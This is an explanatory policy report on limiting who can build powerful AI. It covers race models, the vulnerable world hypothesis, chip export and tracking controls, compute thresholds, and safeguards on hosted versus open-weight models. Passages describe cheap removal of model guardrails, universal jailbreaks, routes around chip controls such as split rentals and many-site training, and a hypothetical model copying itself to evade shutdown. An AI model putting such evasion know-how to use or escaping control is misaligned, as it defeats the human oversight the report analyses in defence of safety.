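An actor can also be more cautious on its own. It assumes that everyone else has decided against the action, considers how good the action is likely to be in that case, and acts only if its estimate exceeds a higher threshold. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which actions are as likely to be good as bad and errors are about as large as the true values. It is 0 for a lone actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, four companies in the example above would release the harmful model about 9% of the time instead of 50%. This method requires no communication, but the actors must know roughly how many others there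 are and how unreliable their own estimates are, and the others must follow the same rule, conditions that real people may seldom meet.

Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by obeying an existing law, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. A conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. The method works only among actors who accept the group's decision. National laws leave the same problem between countries, because the most optimistic country can allow what the others forbid.

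The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic member can block it. A treaty to limit AI development would have this weakness if it took effect only when every builder had signed, and each additional builder would make the weakness worse.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects, drawing on a concession in the original paper, that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries would have stopped. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from some extra unilateral action. Some unilateral actions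 have also gone badly. In 1859 a landowner released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, and they became one of the country's worst pests. The historical argument is good for actions whose worst outcome is damage on that scale, but it is weaker for general AI, where one failure might be too large to recover from.

### How competition raises each builder's risk

So far we have held p constant as builders joined, but competition may raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

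A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself given what the others choose.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, this level is

s = μ / (en)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Below that ceiling, twice as many teams means half as much safety. The reason is that cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. With more rivals, though, the team is less likely to win at all, so it has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous.

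The table gives the probability of disaster at maximum enmity, calculated from the model's formulas. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

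Adding teams usually increases the risk, with an exception in the middle row, where teams know only their own capability. There, the weak teams are the ones that take risks. If skill matters a great deal, a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win, so the risk falls from 1.3% to 0.5%. The risk also rises in these examples when teams know more, because a leading team that can see a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead.

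The finding that a race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities has not held up well in later models. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins, so the better team can lose. In their race between two states, it is usually safer for each to know the other's capability as well as its own, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. This knowledge makes the race more dangerous only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. They also let the loser's system cause a disaster. The original model allowed only the winner's system to do so, which left out the at-least-one effect. The more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes.

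Recent models agree more closely on how the number of competitors affects risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the industry into more firms moves resources towards speed. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

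Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model how the risk of catastrophe changes with the number of companies. Companies gain from finishing early, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all of them, so each of N companies takes into account only one Nth of the hazard that its speed creates. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A common speed limit for three companies would reduce it to 6%. Gan took the 75% from a hypothetical scenario and fitted the model to it, so the numbers are not forecasts, but they show how strongly the incentive to race can depend on one more competitor. In this version of the model, each company poses a smaller share of the danger as the number grows, so the increase comes entirely from faster racing. If each company instead adds a fixed hazard,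 companies may race less hard as more join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan computed, up to five companies.

The models give different results for what a single cautious company can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits to moving more carefully. In the Gan model, rivals slow down only partly, and may speed up if the commercial prize is small compared with what they already have.

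*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that, in theory, two self-interested companies can avoid racing without a government's help if the shared risk is high enough. Restraint is harder when a company can temporarily hide its progress, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Two companies can monitor each other fairly easily, but fifty would need far more monitoring to sustain the same arrangement. Bergal remarked in 2020 that races among a few actors seemed to get more attention than a world where very many people can build AGI, and most models of AI races still have two to five players.

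An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea of competitive pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely with a higher chance of losing everything at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often when their opponent had just done so, and tended to when they were behind. These patterns emerged only in exploratory analysis, after the planned tests had failed. Players also risked only their own winnings. Each race had only two players, so the experiment cannot show how the pressure grows with the number of racers.

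### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what happens when very many people can do enormous harm. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP for over a decade.

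The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes. The world has no dependable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

One kind of black ball in such a world is a technology that puts mass destruction within reach of individuals. If one person in a million would use it, a random group of 50 people almost certainly includes nobody who would, but a group of 10 million includes about ten. The technology doesn't have to be very easy to use if a single use is bad enough. Bostrom imagines a nuclear device that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make, and thinks civilization might survive that. A germ that took the same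 effort to make and killed billions would probably destroy civilization within a few years.

In another kind, powerful actors who don't want a catastrophe are tempted to risk one. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway, fearing that Germany would get the bomb first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. This danger can arise with only two builders. Bostrom's other two kinds are damage that builds up from many small harmful acts, as in a worse version of global warming, and accidents that even well-coordinated actors would not have foreseen.

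Critics can object that no record of harmless inventions could refute Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, since the next invention could always be the catastrophic one. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but holds that nobody should be confident it is false. Critics can also object that it depends on people with destructive motives having the necessary skill and patience, which they often lack. Bostrom responds that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. General AI would weaken this objection further if it could supply the missing skill.

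A world can stop being vulnerable to a dangerous technology if protection becomes affordable before anybody uses the technology. But Bostrom's main remedies are intensive policing and global governance, and many critics think these would be more dangerous than the problem. States have built most of the worst weapons, and a small group could take over a worldwide surveillance system.

### The case for many builders

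The main reason for wanting more builders is the fear that one company or government alone will have general AI. Its leaders could use it to rig elections, crush opposition or dominate other countries, and nobody would have a comparable system to resist with. The same applies if the leaders are honest but don't control their AI. The editors of the *Progressive* magazine made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in the 1970s. They pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published it because they thought secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

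A calculation like the one at the start of this section can also support having more builders. Suppose each builder has a 10% chance of ending up with a system, or with leaders, that will try to seize power. With one builder, the chance that no sound builder has general AI is 10%. With three independent builders, it is 0.1^3, or 0.1%. This makes the world safer only if the sound builders can hold back the others, which depends on whether strong AI systems can check one another.

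Shared mistakes weaken this argument much more than they weaken the argument against many builders. If half of that 10% comes from a flaw that all three builders share, the chance that all of them fail is about 5%, fifty times higher than under independence, and adding builders barely reduces it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes tests of this kind of redundancy in software, in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five models' programs by majority vote improved reliability, but less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

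Several independent actors also help when the right decision is to act. If publishing a safety flaw would be worth +1 on the scale used earlier, a single company would wrongly keep quiet 16% of the time, but five companies would all keep quiet only about 0.01% of the time.

Openness might slow the race. In Gan, companies that immediately publish all their findings slow to the pace that a common speed limit would set, because none can get ahead. Real companies would slow down much less, because they publish late, keep some work private, and have foreign rivals who read what they publish. Publishing everything would also help unwilling builders who were never part of the race.

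### When each argument is stronger

The argument against many builders is strongest when one failure, such as an engineered pandemic, can harm the whole world and nobody can contain it. A thousand responsible builders cannot cancel the harm one malicious builder does with a virus unless they have vaccines or other defences ready. Including private individuals among the builders strengthens the argument, because states and companies screen the people they put in charge, however badly, while nobody screens the general public.

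The argument for having many builders is strongest when the danger is that someone will seize power, because each capable rival is an obstacle. But the rivals must be roughly equal in strength. Ten builders give little protection if one of them has nine-tenths of the computing power. The builders also need to differ in their methods and leadership, and most of their failures must be small enough for the others to survive and learn from.

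The two effects also grow at different rates. When builders are independent, the second and third provide most of the protection against a single bad actor, as the fall from 10% to 0.1% shows. The chance that somebody causes a disaster keeps rising with the fiftieth and the five-hundredth. This favours a small group of independent builders over one or hundreds, although the race models suggest that even a third competitor can add significant risk. Copies of a single model provide little of this protection, because they share the same flaws and someone running a copy on a few chips can't counter a company with a hundred thousand.

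## Controls on chips and computing power

Governments can limit the number of builders by rationing something they all need, and have mostly chosen chips. Chips are easier to ration than algorithms, which can spread to many people within hours. Only one builder can use a chip at a time, and an inspector can visit a building and count the chips in it. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they usually take thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity.

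High-end AI chips also come from only a few factories. These depend on a handful of companies for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Barnett thinks a way to make AI chips without huge factories is unlikely to appear soon, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

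The supply of chips is nevertheless large. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

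### Export rules and rented chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. As it tightened these restrictions in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared they could rent time on them in another country. US officials had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

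The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. The rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a company from an embargoed country access to a significant amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s.

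The rule also applies to chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. Several data centres count as one if they share computing resources or workloads.

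A determined customer could still hide its ownership behind intermediaries, or rent fewer than 750 chips from each of several operators that don't know about one another. If the customer combined those chips for one training run, the data centres would presumably count as linked, but somebody would have to notice the connection. The rule's legal basis may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a new law.

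Closing the rental route makes smuggling more attractive, because Chinese companies had less reason to risk bringing chips into China while renting seemed legal. The bureau now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion unusually likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports on what they shipped and to whom. But Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so investigators who rely on financial and supply-chain data might never find them.

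China can also make its own chips, or design them and pay a factory elsewhere to make them. The November rule makes outsourcing harder by requiring factories to provide more evidence of who designed a chip. It can do little about chips that China both designs and makes, so the United States also restricts exports of chipmaking equipment. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, still describes China as short of chips.

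These controls have little effect on someone who downloads a finished model and needs only a few chips to run it. The November rule also removed an earlier US control on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced.

### Tracking chips after the sale

In Barnett's plan for restraining AI, manufacturers report where they send new chips, and governments gather all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Inspectors and monitoring equipment then check that nobody is using the chips for a prohibited training run.

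Many controls on chips and computing power need no new technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives its highest readiness rating to tracking shipments, periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres, and a medium rating to moving chips into a small number of registered centres.

Barnett also suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent from large operators instead. The new US rule treats renting as a loophole, but whether it is one seems to depend on whether the operator checks its customers. A government can order a large operator to cut off a customer, whereas it would have to find and seize chips that the customer owned.

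Once the chips are in monitored data centres, someone has to distinguish permitted work from prohibited work, ideally without seeing a company's secrets. If rival states don't trust the monitoring equipment, they could demand to see everything that runs on the chips. As a last resort, each could disconnect its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that they have no power. That would also stop the permitted uses, so states would have to give up much more to maintain restraint.

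Secret stockpiles are harder to deal with. A state that expects a ban may buy extra chips beforehand, and it may already have some in military data centres that it won't open to inspectors. Even an honest state would have trouble proving to a rival that it had declared everything.

### Mechanisms on the chip

A chip could also help to enforce the controls on it. In one proposed method of tracking a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Barnett wants new chips to stop working unless they can prove their location, because otherwise their owners could switch the tracking off.

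Other designs would report or restrict what the chip does. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could confirm that a training run had followed agreed rules, or block one that didn't.

Countries would have to trust the design, which is difficult when intelligence agencies may have an interest in weakening it. For example, some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. This would cost more, but they think it would be affordable if the security hardware remained a small part of the chip's price.

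Inspectors would also need to catch tampering at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose examining a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If somebody slips in n compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^n

which is 63% for a batch of 1,000. For 8,000 devices it is over 99.9%, but for 80 it is only about 8%. The check therefore works well if a dangerous training run needs thousands of chips, and badly if it needs dozens. Getting a copy of a powerful model out of the system might require compromising only one device.

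In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave on-chip location tracking and usage monitoring their lowest readiness rating, meaning that neither had even a working prototype. Millions of chips already in use would also lack the new hardware. Aarne and Petrie would register the powerful ones and probably exempt consumer graphics chips. They expect malicious actors to get small amounts of unregistered compute, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models.

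### A legal limit on training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies. It can trigger extra duties, as in the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Barnett's plan would instead ban any training run above the threshold. In either case, a government chooses the threshold because it expects models trained with less compute to be reasonably safe, but better algorithms make that less true every year.

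A chip that does 4×10^14 useful operations a second does about 1.3×10^22 a year, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 8,000 such chips running for a year. If the compute needed for the same capability falls 6-fold a year, one of the estimates discussed earlier, it reaches 10^24 operations after about 2.6 years (ln 100 / ln 6). Eighty chips could then complete the run in a year. Chips like these usually come in servers of eight, so this would take ten servers.

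The table gives the time until fewer chips are enough, including the 750 at which the new US rule begins to apply.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 750 chips are enough | Until 80 are enough | Until one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.2 years | 4.2 years | 8.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The assumed chip speed is somewhat optimistic. It is about 40% of the peak speed of an H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, while Epoch AI's estimates for two Chinese companies assume that training achieves 15% to 35% of that peak. At those speeds, the original run would take roughly 9,000 to 21,000 chips. Needing more chips adds at most about half a year to the 2.6-year wait, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the number of chips. A bigger uncertainty is whether progress continues at the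 same rate, especially for a builder that can't learn from the leaders.

These chips also become harder to find as fewer are needed. Eight thousand H100s are about one in 2,500 of the world's 20 million, and 80 are about one in 250,000. By the time 80 are enough, the world will also have many more chips to search.

Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve brings more and more ordinary users under the law. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, illustrates this problem for limits on running models. Puri used historical cases to estimate the computing power needed for fraud and disinformation campaigns that use small open models. Nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware. Ten old Nvidia chips, available on eBay for a few thousand dollars in total, exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri also measured several legitimate tasks, such as predicting protein structures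 and transcribing phone calls, and each needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also have stopped these tasks.

These campaigns are far less dangerous than an engineered pandemic, and Puri acknowledges that no one has fully proven that small models can carry them out well. But small models are improving quickly. Among more than 5,000 open models, the model size needed to reach a given average score on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year.

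### Frontier models below the threshold

A threshold can also fail at the frontier. The earlier figure for Claude, under 10^26 operations for most models released in 2026, comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outsiders have typically overestimated Claude's training compute. A regulator that relied on their estimates might think a threshold covered models that were actually below it.

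In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5, however, took less pre-training compute than the model before it, which few people had expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers two explanations: AI companies had run short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The chip shortage may be temporary.

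Training compute also seems to explain little of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, describes a review by the evaluator METR, which had access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Its best guess was that the company was using AI to speed up its own research.

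Still, a run slightly below 10^26 operations takes thousands of chips running for a year, which is out of reach for most people. Kaplan's figures are good evidence that 10^26 is a poor boundary between ordinary and frontier models, but not that a small group could build a frontier model.

Some researchers would replace the threshold with a better measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as compute, but not the effects of later training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan also warns that a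 limit on loss alone could encourage companies to do more later training, which may bring its own safety risks. Anthropic would instead assess what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring and how much of the company's AI research is done by AI.

Another option is to limit all the compute that a company spends on improving its models, including experiments. This is harder to evade than a limit on a single training run. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work should count. They would rather include some harmless work than let companies avoid the limit by relabeling research, and they leave out activities that use very little compute.

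But all these measures require access to a company's models or records, and a regulator can't measure the loss of a model it doesn't know exists. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a large cluster leaves physical traces even when its owner refuses to cooperate.

### Training across many sites

A builder could avoid the attention a large cluster would draw by spreading its training over many small ones. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange updates after nearly every step, which requires very fast connections. Low-communication methods can use much slower connections because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sending its changes to the others. The sites then combine the changes and repeat the process from the combined model.

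Spreading the work across many sites doesn't reduce the total compute, and may increase it. But an operation that needed 8,000 chips could split them among a hundred sites with 80 chips each, each site perhaps too small to register. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods, which companies also want for legitimate reasons, such as combining data centres in different cities.

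Governments could respond by limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, which should help against methods that require every site to hold a complete copy of a large model. Governments could also lower the size at which clusters need monitoring, but this would affect more people. Internet providers could look for the regular exchanges of data between sites, though Barnett thinks a competent adversary might be able to disguise them. Intelligence agencies might have to find the sites that these measures miss.

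Spreading training over many sites is a bigger threat when algorithms also improve. A hundred secret sites involve many people and purchases, any of which could expose the operation. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed 6-fold each year, the same builder would need only one site after 2.6 years.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

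| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new methods, including running models for longer | Training across many sites; failure of restrictions on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive on its own | None | None |
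| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence |

The five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve ideas or finished models. Nobody can make the world's researchers forget an algorithm, or prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. By contrast, a government that was powerful and determined enough could find and seize hidden chips, or rebuild a subverted monitoring system.

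In Barnett's analysis, eight of the pathways can lead directly to a dangerous model, and some make others worse. For example, untracked chips let more people use a better algorithm. Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI cheaper to build, for instance by regularly interviewing leading researchers about their work. Restricting research would get much harder if these researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or if AI systems could do the research themselves.

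Barnett defines a "catastrophically dangerous" model broadly, as one that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up AI research, the first models to meet this definition may not be far away, even if they are harmless in themselves.

The ratings are one author's judgments of how hard a development would be to undo, not how likely it is. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prepare for a possible halt to dangerous AI development. Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chipmaking in few places, develop monitoring mechanisms, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and begin talks between the United States and China. The paper doesn't call for a halt now. Barnett argues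 for acting early because nobody knows how to recognise a point of no return before passing it. A sceptic could answer that the same uncertainty would justify tightening controls at any time, whatever the evidence.

### Why running a model is harder to police

Until someone trains a dangerous model, governments only have to monitor clusters large enough to train one. Once such a model exists, they have to monitor every cluster that could run it. If training takes 8,000 chips and running takes ten, the world's 20 million H100 equivalents could make up at most 2,500 clusters large enough to train the model, but two million large enough to run it.

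Watching the smaller clusters would also be more intrusive. A government would have to recognise prohibited work, such as designing a biological weapon, among the ordinary questions people ask an AI model. Or it could allow chips to run only approved models, which would mean controlling the software on many privately owned machines. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult and that never training a dangerous model would be far easier.

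Models that give much better answers when they run for longer are a partial exception. If such a model were dangerous only after an enormous amount of computing, its user would need a large cluster, which governments might already be monitoring. That would help against a person with ten chips, but not against a company with thousands.

The hardest case is a released model that can operate without people, obtain computing power for itself and copy itself to new servers. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

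### Buying time

Defenders of chip controls can accept nearly all of this. If the controls can limit who reaches a capability first and delay everyone else, the capability doesn't have to stay scarce forever.

The erosion formula also gives a rough estimate of how long a control can delay a builder. If the control limits the builder to a tenth of the compute that the leaders used, and the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, the builder reaches each capability about 1.3 years after the leaders. At a hundredth of the compute, the delay is 2.6 years. With a 3-fold fall, the delays are 2.1 and 4.2 years. The same delay applies to each new capability for as long as the control holds, so governments get repeated chances to prepare. The delay would be shorter for a builder who can copy or distil the leaders' models.

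ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the American companies. On these figures, about half the possible lead depends on protecting models and research, which chip controls don't do. ChinaTalk also points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. American companies could therefore give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect, which supports a slowdown. But export controls would also set China back less than one might expect, even if they took away a large share of its chips.

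Amodei wants to use export controls to widen the American lead, so that companies in democracies can slow down without letting China overtake them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asks how large a lead would be enough. Nobody Qian spoke to in Washington had a clear answer, and many people describe China as catching up even when its models consistently score lower. If the goal is always a bigger lead, companies may use the extra time from controls to advance the frontier instead of making it safer.

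A more drastic control would stop the production of new AI chips. Barnett and colleagues think that rival states could easily verify such a moratorium, because advanced chip factories are few, large and fragile, and that it might delay dangerous AI by decades. A delay that long seems optimistic while algorithms keep improving. If their efficiency grows 6-fold a year, existing chips could do the work of six times as many after one year and 36 times as many after two. Algorithmic progress would probably slow as researchers ran short of compute for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

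How much a delay helps depends on the danger. Keeping a rival behind may be enough to stop it from using the most capable AI to dominate others, and chip controls can help with this as long as the leaders themselves behave well. But a lead is not enough when the danger comes from AI reaching a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a virus. In that case, an extra 2.6 years helps only if governments and companies use the time to screen orders for dangerous materials, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines.

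## Safeguards built into models

Limits on chips can delay someone who wants to train a model but hardly affect someone who already has one. Developers try to prevent misuse of finished models mainly through safeguards in the model or in the service around it. How well these work depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. An open-weight or stolen model runs on whatever hardware its user chooses.

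### Safeguards on a hosted model

Developers usually begin by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. They reward refusals until the model also declines similar requests it has not seen before. This tendency is part of the weights, so every copy starts out with it, but anyone who has a copy can remove it by changing the weights.

Removing a model's safeguards is cheap and does little damage to its other abilities. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite experiments in which removal took a few hundred dollars of computing or less. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic altered a copy of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai launched in August 2026. The altered copy refused less often but could still do most of its normal tasks.

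Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models on requests that a terrorist might make. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100 for safety with its guardrails and about 3 without them. Users don't have to remove the guardrails themselves, since the largest public repository of models held over 29,000 entries advertised as uncensored or unprotected. The test measured whether a model supplied an answer but didn't assess whether anyone could carry out an attack with it. The group found almost no evidence of terrorists using these models.

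Many hosts also use filters, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, mentions that Anthropic screens requests to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. These filters are separate from the weights, so a downloaded copy comes without them, and a thief has no reason to add any. Mistral has published a small filter that anyone can attach to an open model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This helps a business that wants a safe product, but a malicious user can leave it off.

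A filter that looks at one request at a time can miss a dangerous project split into harmless-looking questions, so hosts also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and cut off customers who misuse the model. In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could discover this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. The company banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could not have done any of this if the same people had been running a downloaded or stolen copy.

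Toh and Jain list the powers that a host has and that a publisher of weights loses over every downloaded copy:

- monitoring how people use the model
- limiting how many requests a user can make
- detecting unusual activity
- cutting off a user
- updating the safeguards
- investigating abuse
- discontinuing the model

A publisher can still release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Toh and Jain add that safety tests on the original model are weak evidence of how safe the versions other people make from it are, and that those versions may go untested.

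Safeguards on hosted models also fail. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a host can repair the weakness for all its customers at once. Some hosts let customers train a model further, which can also weaken its safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, concludes from this that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. Toh and Jain reply that a host can detect an attempt to weaken safeguards this way and cut off the customer.

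### Keeping the weights secret

A company that hosts a model can control how it is used only as long as nobody steals the weights. Companies can encrypt the weights, limit who may copy them, and restrict how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. A one-terabyte model takes about 12 days to send at one megabyte a second, which gives security staff time to notice, but less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and proposes five levels of security. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

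Stealing a model is less harmful than publishing it if the thief keeps the copy secret. A state that steals a model to gain an advantage over its rivals has good reason not to share it, so the number of people who can misuse the model may stay small. But a second leak could make the model available to everyone, and the original developer could do nothing about it.

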